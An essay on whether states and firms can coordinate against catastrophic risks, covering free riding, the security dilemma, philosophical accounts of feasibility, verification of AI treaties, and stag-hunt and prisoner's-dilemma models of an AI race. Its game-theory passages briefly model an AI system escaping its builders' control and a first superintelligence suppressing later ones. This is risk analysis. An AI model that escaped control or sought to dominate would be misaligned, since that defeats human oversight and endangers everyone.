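# Can the world coordinate against catastrophic risks, and should it settle for partial success?

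## Catastrophic risks that no single actor can remove

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to humanity worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One government or company can reduce its own contribution to such a risk but usually cannot eliminate it, because others can keep building the weapons, running the experiments or burning the fuel. Scholars of international relations and economics have long asked whether enough governments and companies can agree to hold back. If they probably cannot, the next question is how much partial success to settle for.

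In 2026 some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems said they faced this problem themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that slowing AI development would likely be a good thing, and that it expected to slow or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It added that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in front. Dawn reported that earlier that year Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to hold back potentially dangerous AI even when rivals were close to matching it. Governments reason about each other in much the same way. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

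### The basic terms

An existential risk is the extreme kind of global catastrophic risk. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) defines it as a risk that threatens humanity's premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A nuclear war could be an existential catastrophe or a lesser one. Some models suggest that a regional war with 100 weapons would cool the climate enough to put two billion people at risk of starvation. That figure may be too pessimistic, and even a war that did this would probably not end humanity. In one model of an exchange of 4,000 weapons, temperatures fall by about 8°C and no food grows for four or five years. Survivors might hold out in parts of Australia and New Zealand, but their position would be very precarious.

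In a coordination problem, in the broad sense, actors choosing separately reach an outcome that all or most of them like less than one they could reach together. For example, most countries would prefer a world where everyone cuts the emissions that cause climate change to the one they get when each decides alone.

Resolution means changing the situation so that the dangerous behaviour stops permanently. A ban on engineering deadlier pathogens would count as resolution if every state joined it and kept enforcing it in its own laboratories.

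Management lowers the chance of a catastrophe, or the harm from one, while the underlying coordination problem remains. Reflecting sunlight back into space to cool the planet would only manage climate change, since the greenhouse gases would still be there. The Global Priorities Project points out that, in the worst case, a thick reflective layer could fail and, if nobody restored it within a few months, very rapid warming would follow.

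A partial outcome falls short of resolution in whom it binds, what it restricts, how long it lasts or how much risk it removes. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The agreement covers only two countries and one use of AI, and it does not limit how capable AI systems may become. It is also a form of management, so the two categories overlap. But management does not require an agreement. A country can, for example, stockpile vaccines for its own people.

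### Why the risks get too little effort

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Safety from a worldwide catastrophe is a public good for the whole planet, so a country that pays for it bears the full cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and averts $10 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over the world's people. A country with 4% of the world's population would get only $0.4 billion of that benefit, so it declines to pay, although the world would come out $9 billion ahead. In general, a country with a share *s* of the benefit *B* gains from acting alone only if *sB* is larger than the cost *C*, while the world gains whenever *B* is larger than *C*. When *C* falls between *sB* and *B*, each country does best by letting others pay, which economists call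 free riding.

This argument is right, but it explains less than people sometimes claim. If the same measure averted $100 billion of expected harm, the country's own share would be $4 billion, and paying for the measure would be in its own interest. A catastrophe that might kill a large part of a country's own citizens looks more like this second case, at least for big countries and cheap measures. A single powerful state might also avert some dangers for everyone without partners, for example by deflecting an asteroid. So if large governments neglect even precautions whose benefits at home would exceed their cost, free riding can't be the only reason.

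Ordinary politics is probably part of the explanation. The political scientist Daniel Drezner observes that voters reward leaders for responding to a crisis but seldom give them credit for preventing one, because voters rarely think about what would have happened otherwise. People are also bad at feeling the difference between large numbers. The Global Priorities Project cites a 1992 study in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88. A similar insensitivity plausibly affects how officials weigh a disaster that would kill millions against one that would kill everyone, though paying to save birds is different from setting a defence budget.

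Most of those who would benefit from humanity's survival will live in the future, and they have no vote. The present generation can free ride on them by enjoying the savings from inaction and leaving them the danger. This neglect is more serious if one accepts the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. He reasoned that only killing everybody cuts off all of later history. Some governments do consider the far future, and have looked as far as a million years ahead when judging the safety of nuclear waste storage.

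Within a country, a state can overcome free riding by taxing people and passing laws. No authority above states can do the same to them, so a state joins a treaty only if it consents. International relations theorists call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a common government, not necessarily disorder. In The Regulatory Review's *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, Manfred Kohler, the founder of the Regulatory Institute, complains that international law has no adequate mechanism to compel states to cooperate on such risks. He adds that bodies such as the World Health Organization often lack the power to respond effectively. He thinks the gap is worst for biological risks, where one state's failure to act can make the problem unmanageable for all the others.

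Kohler would like a treaty that lets its members force one another to act against an urgent existential risk. States would still have to consent to this treaty, and he grants that it conflicts with the established order of international agreements. His second proposal, which is cleverer, is for one major power to insist, whenever it amends an agreement on trade or anything else, on a clause that suspends its obligations towards any partner that ignores such a risk. This would not require a world authority, but the power would have to be willing to risk its other interests.

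Cooperation between states is hard without a central authority over them, but it is possible. The Montreal Protocol, which regulates ozone-depleting substances, came into force in 1989 with no central body to enforce it. Nearly every state has ratified it, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover fully by about the middle of this century, even though the generation that made the change will not live to see many of the benefits.

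### Firms have a government above them

Companies in a race can look as trapped as states. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in remarks reported by Fortune (2026) that the head of every main AI company probably wants to "disarm". He thinks none can do it alone, because competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove its chief. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model of firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The firms expect to gain from reaching AGI below a critical market size, but above it they race even though success has a negative expected value.

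Firms can escape this trap, however, because every firm operates under a government that can change the rules for all the competitors on its territory at once. None of them then loses ground to the others by being careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine remedies including mergers, regulation of resources, devices that commit firms to restraint, and a cautious public developer, and find that these improve welfare in some environments but not all. States in the US have begun to pass AI safety laws, but the lead sponsors of three such laws still saw a need for a voluntary deal as well. In a letter published through the New York State Assembly (2026), they asked the leading companies to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing development.

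This also affects how much to believe companies that say they cannot stop. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied to one such plea, "They could just stop." Anthropic's answer, that one company pausing alone would mostly change who is ahead, is reasonable. It is less persuasive from a company that opposes rules that would bind its rivals too. The New York legislator Alex Bores has accused OpenAI of doing this by fighting proposals for mandatory outside audits.

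Governments have no such way out. The United States could order every AI company on its soil to slow down, but it could not order a Chinese company to do the same. Bessent's remark shows how competition between governments also keeps companies racing, because a government that could free its companies from their race chooses not to when it believes it is in a race of its own.

### The security dilemma

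Free riders want a benefit without contributing to it, but states that build weapons often want to avoid being at another state's mercy. The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for the resulting problem, and Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, divide it into two steps. Leaders first face a dilemma of interpretation, over whether the other side is arming to protect itself or to change things by force. They then face a dilemma of response, over whether to deter or to reassure. Mistakes in either direction are harmful. In the mid-1930s the British government had to choose between confronting a rearming Germany, which might inflame German nationalism, and accepting its new military status, which might let Germany get ahead. Leaders who treat a harmless neighbour as hostile can create a hostility that neither side wanted. Booth and Wheeler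 call that result the security paradox, and complain that many writers confuse it with the dilemma that produced it.

Better intelligence helps only up to a point. First, the same weapon can serve defensive or offensive purposes. American officials under George W. Bush presented missile defence as protection against a few missiles from Iran or North Korea, while critics, including some in potential target countries, thought it could intercept the missiles that survived an American first strike. Second, nobody can fully know another government's intentions, let alone those of the people who will run it in twenty years. Even if Chinese leaders trusted one American administration, they would have no guarantee about the next.

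AI fits this pattern well, since the same system can serve as a research assistant and as a cyberweapon. Proposals to limit AI are ambiguous too. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American initiative to restrict a capability as "a trap". In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for both a worldwide slowdown that would include China and continued limits on selling it advanced chips. Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes China's state-run Global Times calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei may have been entirely sincere about the danger, but a reader in Beijing had no way to be sure, and the chip controls gave reason for doubt.

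Booth and Wheeler argue that the dilemma ends once leaders decide that the other side definitely is a threat. Leaders then face a "strategic challenge", and the natural response is to compete. Bessent, who is certain that China will not pause, and President Trump, who has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", both seem to have settled the dilemma this way. They may be right, but if they are wrong, the United States and China are heading into a security paradox.

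### Three logics

The conclusions people draw from this depend a good deal on their existing beliefs about world politics, which Booth and Wheeler sort into three "logics".

*Fatalist* logic holds that human nature and anarchy make security competition between states inescapable. Its best-known modern form is the offensive realism of the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who argues that the structure of the international system forces even states that only want safety to act aggressively. On this view, states may cooperate when it serves their immediate interests, but no prudent government relies on that cooperation lasting.

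According to *mitigator* logic, anarchy persists but does not have to be so grim. Rules, habits of diplomacy and mutual openness can dampen competition for a time, though they cannot end it. Booth and Wheeler's main example is the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to understand how threatening Soviet forces looked from the West, offered to eliminate the most alarming of them, and so began to wind down the Cold War.

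In *transcender* logic, the present order is a product of history that people could replace, though with great difficulty. The strongest evidence for this view is Western Europe, where states that fought each other for centuries no longer target one another and war between them is practically unthinkable. Booth and Wheeler find this the most hopeful model. A fatalist can reply that Western Europe had American protection and a common Soviet enemy while its states learned to live in peace, and humanity as a whole has neither.

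The view that the world should manage catastrophic risks because it will not solve the coordination problem seems to be a mitigator's view, although some people reach it from fatalist premises. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 fits the mitigator's approach. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes the plan and Trump's assurance to reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A consistent fatalist would put most effort into winning the race. Kohler's treaty, with its power to compel, is closer to the transcenders' position. The verified slowdown that Anthropic describes is harder to classify. It would regulate the rivalry while taking it as given, as a mitigator would, but if every developer joined and kept to it permanently, it would come close to resolving the problem.

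Booth and Wheeler devised the three logics for military rivalry, so they need some adapting to cover emissions or laboratory safety, where fear of attack matters less. The logics also describe beliefs about the international system as a whole, whereas resolution concerns one danger at a time. States are now repairing the ozone layer without having first abolished international anarchy. One person can therefore believe, without contradiction, that an ozone-style treaty could end some environmental threats for good, that nuclear rivals can at best keep their arsenals from going off, and that nobody will stop the race to build more powerful AI.

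## What it means for a global agreement to be feasible

When Bessent said that the United States could not pause AI development, he presumably meant that a pause without China would be pointless, not that Washington lacked the power to order one. People who call coordination against catastrophic risks infeasible can mean any of four things:

- An agreement is impossible.
- An agreement is improbable, for whatever reason.
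- An agreement would fail even if governments tried to make it work.
- An agreement might work for a time but would not last.

Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another. If agreements never come about by accident, the chance of getting one is the chance that governments seriously try, multiplied by the chance that they succeed if they try. That comes to 3% if governments have a 5% chance of trying and a 60% chance of succeeding, and also if they have a 60% chance of trying and a 5% chance of succeeding. In the first case, the main task is to persuade governments to try. In the second, persuasion would achieve little until somebody designs a better agreement. Whether an agreement would last is a separate question. A working agreement with a 5% chance of collapse each year has only about a 36% chance of surviving for twenty years.

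An imaginary case helps compare the main philosophical accounts of feasibility. Ten states own all the computers that can train the most powerful AI systems. Diplomats have written a treaty that caps the size of training runs and takes effect once all ten leaders sign. Each leader has the legal authority to sign and the means to enforce the cap at home, but none of them will sign.

### Possibility, probability and trying

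The philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), start from the rough idea that something is feasible if people could actually bring it about. They distinguish hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, which make an outcome impossible, from soft constraints, such as economic systems, institutions and culture, which only make it less likely. The ten-state treaty breaks no hard constraint, so it is feasible in the yes-or-no sense, but so is almost every treaty ever proposed, including one that would merge the ten states into a single country.

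A more useful account would allow for degrees of feasibility. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, suggest that an action is feasible if the agent has a reasonable probability of success conditional on trying. They reject mere possibility as too generous a test, because a person with no medical training might complete a delicate brain operation by luck, and nobody would call that feasible (though Kant thought an aim could be a duty as long as nobody had shown it to be impossible). They also reject probability alone as too strict. A father may be so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed on Saturday and miss his daughter's hockey game, but nothing prevents him from going.

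Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, turns this idea into a scale. She writes the feasibility of an outcome *O* as

SF(*O*) = P(*O* | max *A*),

where max *A* is the best action open to any agent for bringing *O* about. Effort does not enter into it. A man who stages his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage may use up all his time and money, but that makes the performance hard, which is different from infeasible. What matters is how likely the outcome is once he has chosen to act.

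On either version, signing is feasible for each of the ten leaders. Whether the treaty itself is feasible is harder to judge, because no leader can bring it into force alone.

### Who has to try

If "trying" means that all ten leaders try, the treaty is almost certain to succeed, since trying to bring it into force includes signing it. The treaty then counts as highly feasible, but only because we have assumed that the leaders will coordinate. If "trying" means that one leader tries while the other nine behave as expected, the treaty is almost certain to fail.

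Lawford-Smith addresses this problem by asking which groups are agents. A fruit-pickers' union can harvest a vineyard before the grapes spoil because it has a procedure for making decisions and coordinating its members. A crowd in which only one person is willing to pick has no such procedure, so it makes little sense to ask what would happen if the crowd tried. A state is more like the union, even if its procedure can be awkward (an American president who signs a treaty still needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate), while ten rival states are more like the crowd. Lawford-Smith explicitly wants to avoid a definition so loose that global carbon neutrality counts as feasible merely because every country could do its part. In *Feasibility: Individual and Collective*, Zofia Stemplowska similarly argues that some demands on groups look feasible but are not, and she proposes revising the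 conditional account to reflect this.

Brennan and Southwood accept governments and companies as agents, but they warn against changing the meaning of "we" partway through an argument. People who say "we ought to do this" often have a particular "them" in mind. "Humanity must agree to stop" is an example, since humanity has no way of deciding anything.

Lawford-Smith counts other people's unwillingness, but not the agent's own, as part of the circumstances in which an agent acts. Kim Jong-un could easily lift the restrictions on leaving North Korea, so lifting them is highly feasible for him. Taking in North Korean immigrants is not very feasible for Australia, because he won't lift them. Likewise, the treaty has low feasibility for each of the ten leaders because the other nine are unwilling, and no leader can cite his own refusal as a further obstacle. By the same reasoning, the American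 government can't count its own reluctance among the obstacles to a worldwide pause.

The formula also leaves a little hope, because the best action may be something other than signing. Lawford-Smith imagines that Stephanie could get Jonathan to run ten kilometres by threatening to spike his vegan meals with dairy products. His run is then feasible in one sense, even if he would never choose it. A powerful state might similarly use trade sanctions or money to get the others to sign. If the nine other leaders refuse because they expect cheating, one leader might do more for the treaty by paying for inspectors than by signing first, but inspectors will hardly help if the others refuse because they want to win the race.

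### Refusing and being unable

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, argues that a person who will never do something may still be able to do it. He proposes that a person can do something if and only if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. Drawing the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack is possible, but nobody has the ability to do it, because trying harder makes no difference. By this test, a leader who refuses to sign an agreement is still able to sign it if she would succeed by trying.

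Estlund extends the point to people who can't bring themselves to act. He observes that some men can't stand to be at a business meeting with a woman. Whoever arranges the meeting may have to allow for this, but the men still have a duty not to discriminate. Southwood and Gilabert (2016), by contrast, treat this kind of incapacity as a problem for accounts based on trying, and argue that one attempt to explain it away fails.

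If Estlund is right, leaders can't escape a duty to sign a treaty by pointing out that they never will. But his argument gives no reason to expect them to sign, and he himself says that an institutional proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave. Some refusals are also not purely matters of will. A leader whose successor would withdraw from the treaty within a month can sign it but may be unable to keep the country in it.

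### Motivation as a scarce resource

Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, doubts that an account of feasibility should assume that people will try. Lawford-Smith makes this assumption largely to avoid excusing people from moral responsibility, but Wiens thinks such moral judgments should stay out of the definition. He starts from the economist's production possibility frontier, the boundary of what an economy can produce with its available inputs, and widens the inputs to include institutions and motivation as well as money and technology. People can convert some of these resources into others, or invest them to have more later. An outcome is feasible only if people can get from their present resources to a stock that would enable them to bring it about.

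They must also be able to meet all the requirements together. In Wiens's illustration, a goal needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. Each may be attainable separately while the combination is not, because acquiring one uses up another. For example, a president who uses all her political capital to win over her own legislature may have none left to win over rivals abroad.

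On Wiens's account, the ten refusals do not settle whether the treaty is feasible. He rules out only what people cannot be motivated to do, which is much narrower than what they currently refuse to do. The treaty is infeasible if no available course of bargaining, persuasion or institution-building could produce ten willing leaders in time. If some course could, the treaty may be feasible, but this is not guaranteed because Wiens gives only a necessary condition. He adds that a lack of motivation need not come from selfishness. Decent governments may hold back when the stakes are high and they lack assurance that others will cooperate. He thinks this is probably what happened when international economic cooperation collapsed between the world wars.

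Wiens's account seems to suit international politics better than one that assumes everyone tries, since willingness is usually the scarcest resource. But it is hard to apply, since Wiens doubts that anyone can estimate the frontier with confidence, especially beyond the medium term. If he is right, nobody can say with confidence whether an AI treaty will be feasible in thirty years.

Wiens also disagrees with Lawford-Smith about whether a feasible outcome has to last. She counts an action as a means to an outcome only if the result would be more or less stable. He replies that balancing a spinning top on its point is feasible, even though a nudge will knock it over. Much of this disagreement disappears once people say how long they want the outcome to last, as Lawford-Smith suggests. The treaty might be feasible for five years but not permanently.

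### Success by fluke

If all ten leaders unexpectedly signed the treaty, it would be natural to conclude that it had been feasible all along. Campaigners often reason this way from history. They argue that abolishing the slave trade looked hopeless and then happened, so ambitious goals that look hopeless now may be feasible too.

Southwood and Wiens (2016), in *"Actual" Does Not Imply "Feasible"*, argue that something can happen by fluke without having been feasible. In the Second World War, the rear gunner Nicholas Alkemade jumped from a stricken aircraft without a parachute, fell about 18,000 feet into pine trees and snow, and sprained his leg. Although he survived, his survival was not feasible when he jumped. They call an event a fluke if it would happen in too small a proportion of the possible situations that share the relevant circumstances. Similarly, if a treaty's ten signatures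 depended on ten unlikely changes of mind in the same week, the treaty was infeasible beforehand even though it came about.

Southwood and Wiens argue that the success of abolition can't by itself show that it wasn't a fluke, though they don't claim it was one. Counting successes doesn't help much either. Many failed attempts left no record, so nobody can say what share of apparently hopeless causes succeeded. Past cases are useful when historians can identify what produced the change and the same causes could operate now.

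An infeasible goal may still be worth pursuing. Alkemade had no duty to survive, but Southwood and Wiens think he arguably had a duty to try, since he had a great deal to gain and jumping was hardly worse than staying in the plane. A campaign for the ten-state treaty is similar if failure would leave everyone roughly where they were, but not if governments neglect their other defences while they wait for the treaty to be signed.

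### Professor Procrastinate

Should a planner aim at the best joint plan, or at the best act given what others will in fact do? Philosophers have debated a simpler version of this question through Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example of Professor Procrastinate, which Estlund retells. The professor has a duty to accept a book review for a journal and write it, and he could do both. The question is whether he should accept, given that if he does, he will keep putting the work off and never write the review.

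Suppose the result is worth 10 if the reviewer accepts and writes the review, 6 if he declines and the journal finds somebody else, and 0 if he accepts and writes nothing. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him, which is worth 10. Actualists think he should decline, because he would not actually write the review if he accepted, and 6 is better than 0.

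The possibilist recommends a step that will predictably leave the journal without a review, while the actualist lets the professor escape a duty by being lazy. Actualists must also hold that he ought to accept and write the review, yet ought not to accept it, which sounds like a contradiction. Jackson and Pargetter reply that a duty to do two things together does not imply a duty to do either one by itself. Estlund agrees with them on this point of logic, noting that steak with steak sauce is good, but it doesn't follow that the sauce is good without the steak.

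A government can be in the professor's position when its own later conduct is in doubt. It might sign a treaty that the opposition will abandon after winning the next election, when other states already rely on the treaty. Here the actualist's advice seems better. The government should seek a weaker commitment that it will keep, unless it can bind its successors to the stronger one.

Other states' conduct is different, because a government doesn't choose it. Even a possibilist can accept that an American planner has to take Chinese decisions as given, insofar as American actions don't affect them. Treating all ten states as one procrastinating professor would again mistake the crowd for a union. So the planner should choose the best act given what the others will do, rather than simply carry out her country's part of an ideal plan and hope that they carry out theirs. Lawford-Smith describes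 the same attitude towards an unreliable partner. Someone who strongly expects him not to do his part will arrange to succeed without him, and he may deserve blame for being the kind of person others have to plan around.

An actualist, who plans around what others will actually do, must also consider how they will respond to what she does. If an offer of inspections would change three of nine refusals, a planner who treats all nine as fixed is making a mistake by the actualist's own standard. The belief threshold, which is how likely the others must be to cooperate before restraint becomes the better choice, depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. Even someone who doesn't act as if the best joint plan were already in force can use it to see which easy steps today would keep it available.

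### Technical and political feasibility

Engineers usually ask whether a measure would work if governments wanted it. Much of their work on AI agreements concerns verification, or how each side checks that the others are complying. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, review a wide range of verification methods and estimate how soon they could be ready.

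Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of who owns AI chips and where they are as highly feasible, and estimate that it would take less than a year to develop. Physical inspections, in which foreign inspectors visit data centres, count chips and install cameras, are already technically feasible. Chips that report their own location would take at least two years to develop. Such a chip could show roughly where it is by how quickly it answers servers around the world, but engineers would have to stop a hostile state from extracting the secret key that identifies it. Checking what the chips are doing is harder than finding them. One method is to re-run part of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust, but they call building such a facility "a tall order".

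All these estimates assume strong political will among the major powers, which Scher and Thiergart compare to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but on a global scale. They also assume that states might spend billions of dollars on evading the rules, which is a demanding test for verification, but they leave out enforcement. A high rating therefore suggests that verification would succeed if governments tried it, but provides almost no evidence about whether they will try. In the earlier example, better verification might raise the chance of success given trying from 60% to 90%, but with a 5% chance of trying, the overall chance would rise only from 3% to 4.5%.

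That calculation may understate the value of engineering, because better technology can make governments more willing. Scher and Thiergart note that access can often substitute for technology. States could begin inspections soon, but they would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings. Secure chips would require less access but more research. Wiens describes this kind of conversion between resources. A government that would never admit inspectors might accept a chip that reveals only its general location.

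In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" that would block training runs above a set amount of computing power. Unlike Scher and Thiergart, they say they do not assume political will already exists. But they take most of their mechanisms from the earlier review, and they describe what a pause would require while still not estimating how likely governments are to want one. That likelihood could change quickly after a shock.

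They do identify a technical reason why an agreement might not last. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability, so a fixed cap on computing power gradually stops working. Even if the ten states signed the treaty and fully complied, it might no longer protect them within a few years unless they kept agreeing to lower the cap.

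## Temptation to defect or lack of assurance

A leader may refuse to sign a treaty because she wants to get ahead whatever the others do, a situation game theorists model as a prisoner's dilemma. Or she may be willing to hold back but doubt that the others will, which they model as a stag hunt. Inspectors can reassure a leader who doubts the others, but one who would cheat even on partners she trusted will comply only if she faces a penalty for cheating.

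### The two games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Arms races are the standard example. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a simple one in which two countries each decide whether to build weapons. Building costs 1 unit, and a country that ends up with more weapons than the other takes everything the other owns, which is worth 10. Your payoff comes first in each cell.

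| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You refrain | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| You build | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Building gets you 9 instead of 0 if the rival refrains, and −1 instead of −10 if the rival builds. So you build, the rival builds for the same reasons, and you both pay for weapons that gain neither of you anything. A sincere promise from the rival to refrain would not help, because you could then get 9 by building. Countries that face each other repeatedly can sometimes sustain restraint by threatening to retaliate later, but that threat is weak if a single round could settle the contest permanently.

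The stag hunt takes its name from a story about two hunters. They can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| You hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a stag hunt, neither hunter is tempted to betray a reliable partner, because half a stag is better than a hare. But a hunter whose partner has gone after a hare should do the same. The game therefore has two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing course alone. Both players prefer the outcome where they catch the stag, but they may still end up with hares.

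Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If you think your partner will hunt the stag with probability *p*, then joining in is worth 4*p* on average, and the hare is worth 3 for certain. You should join in only if *p* is at least 75%, which is the belief threshold of this game. If a hare were worth only 1, the threshold would be 25%. In general, let *R* be your payoff when both sides cooperate, *T* when you alone defect, *S* when you alone cooperate and *P* when both defect. The belief threshold is then

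(*P* − *S*) / [(*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)].

*P* − *S* is what you lose by cooperating when the other side defects, and *R* − *T* is what you gain by cooperating when the other side cooperates too.

How confident players must be in each other before they cooperate can matter as much as whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. A stag hunt offers better prospects for cooperation, but if two hunters each need to be 75% confident that the other will hunt stag, and each is only 70% confident, both will hunt hares.

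### A race between two countries

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, applied both games to AI in a March 2026 essay. He imagines two countries that could race to build artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. In his example, you live in one of them and believe the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first and 60% if the rival does. If neither country rushes, the eventual risk is only 10%. If humanity survives, the resulting world order may favour you, favour the rival or fall somewhere in between.

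Carlsmith does not say how much better one world order would be than another, so the values that follow are not his. Count extinction as 0 and an order that favours you as 1. Let *v* be the value to you of an order that favours the rival, and put the shared order halfway between, at (1 + *v*)/2. If both countries rush, assume that each is equally likely to be first. Your payoffs are then:

- Both hold back: 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 = 0.45 + 0.45*v*
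- Only you rush: 0.5
- Only the rival rushes: 0.4*v*
- Both rush: (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.4*v*) = 0.25 + 0.2*v*

If the rival rushes, you do better by rushing too for every *v* up to 1, because being first gives you both a safer world and a better one. If the rival holds back, you do better by holding back only if 0.45 + 0.45*v* is more than 0.5, which means that *v* must exceed about 0.11. Below that value the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. The risks of extinction are the same in both cases, and only how much you would mind living in the rival's world differs. Somebody will race against a country that has stopped if they think its world would be hardly better than extinction, but not if they think it would be merely a good deal worse than their own.

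The table below gives the payoffs at *v* = 0.4. It assumes that the rival sees the contest as a mirror image, with itself as the safer builder. Both countries could easily believe this of themselves, even though at most one can be right.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.63, 0.63 | 0.16, 0.50 |
| You rush | 0.50, 0.16 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Compared with rushing, a government that holds back loses 0.17 if its rival rushes and gains 0.13 if its rival also holds back. The belief threshold is therefore 0.17/0.30, or about 57%. It rises to 84% at *v* = 0.2 and falls to 29% at *v* = 0.7. So two governments could agree entirely about the danger and both prefer a joint slowdown, but still race because each gives the other only an even chance of keeping to it.

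The result also depends heavily on the 10% figure. At *v* = 0.4, a country whose rival goes slowly is better off holding back too only if this brings the eventual risk of extinction below about 29%. If both countries slowed down but did little with the time to make AI safer, the stag hunt could turn back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Carlsmith also describes a more hopeful version, in which your own rush adds to the danger from the rival's. Suppose both countries finish their systems, either system could kill everyone, and the two safety efforts fail independently. If both rush, humanity's chance of survival is only 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. At *v* = 0.4, rushing against a rushing rival is worth 0.14 and holding back is worth 0.16, so you should hold back whatever the rival does. But if the first superintelligence could prevent any later one from doing harm, as many people who write about the race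 assume, the second builder would add no danger and the earlier numbers would still apply.

### Whether the AI contest is an arms race

Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that the contest may not be an arms race at all. She changes her arms race in two steps. In the "suicide race", if either country builds, both lose everything they own. Neither should then build, and the fact that others might is no reason to hurry. In the "safety-or-suicide race", if either or both build, there is a 50% chance of this disaster, and otherwise the winner takes the loser's property as before. A country's average payoff is then −1 if it builds alone, −10 if it alone refrains, −6 if both build and still 0 if neither does. Each country should therefore do what the other does.

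Grace's payoffs imply that the contest is an ordinary arms race if the chance of disaster is below 45%, a stag hunt between 45% and 90%, and a game in which nobody should build above 90%. She says that the numbers are made up, and that the real cost of extinction is far more than ten times the cost of the research. A higher cost of extinction would lower the 45% limit. But in her example, with a 50% chance of disaster, the belief threshold is still 80%. She has shown that racing need not be rational, but she hasn't shown that stopping would be.

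The writer Hunter Ash argues the opposite. He thinks nuclear deterrence works because a country can build the bomb without using it and can strike back if attacked. But he says building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that held back could not retaliate against one that cheated. He concludes that stopping makes sense only for people who put the chance of doom "well north of 50%".

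The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Ash and answers him with a small model. Let *W* be the gain from winning the race with a safe system and *D* the size of the loss if the winner's system escapes control. If neither side builds, nothing happens. A country that builds alone gains *W* if its system is safe and loses *D* if it is not, so it prefers to hold back alongside a restrained rival once the chance of doom exceeds

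*W* / (*W* + *D*).

Ash's 50% threshold is correct only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the game becomes a stag hunt at a 10% chance of doom, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%. The heads of several leading AI companies have given estimates of at least 10% or said the risk is not negligible. By their own assessments, then, an agreement not to build should be possible in game-theoretic terms.

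The algebra is right, but it makes cooperation "possible" only in a weak sense. When the chance of doom has only just passed 10%, the belief threshold is close to 100%, so a country would have to be almost certain that its rival would hold back. At a 20% chance of doom, the threshold is 44%. That figure assumes that losing the race is as bad as winning is good. If losing were five times as bad, the threshold would be 71%. Ash's fear of being left defenceless makes cooperation harder to achieve, and governments are likely to feel that fear strongly, but the contest is still a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

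The decision to cooperate or defect also depends on the personal payoffs of the people who make it. A reader commenting on the essay points out that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely, and so might accept a gamble that would be terrible for everybody else. The reply was that heads of government probably don't think this way yet, though heads of AI companies may.

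A country can also divide its effort between safety and speed, rather than only race or stop. Another of Grace's models allows this and assumes that half the benefit of one side's safety work reaches the other. In one example, the model favors a country putting everything into safety and letting its rival win, even though the rival puts everything into speed and has somewhat worse values, and an unsafe system has only a 7% chance of causing doom. Making the likely winner half as safe as it could be is worth more than the country's chance of coming first. This result depends on the rival using the country's safety research, which it might not do. Grace says that the models probably aren't very good, and she claims only that the answer is sensitive to assumptions that reasonable people could dispute.

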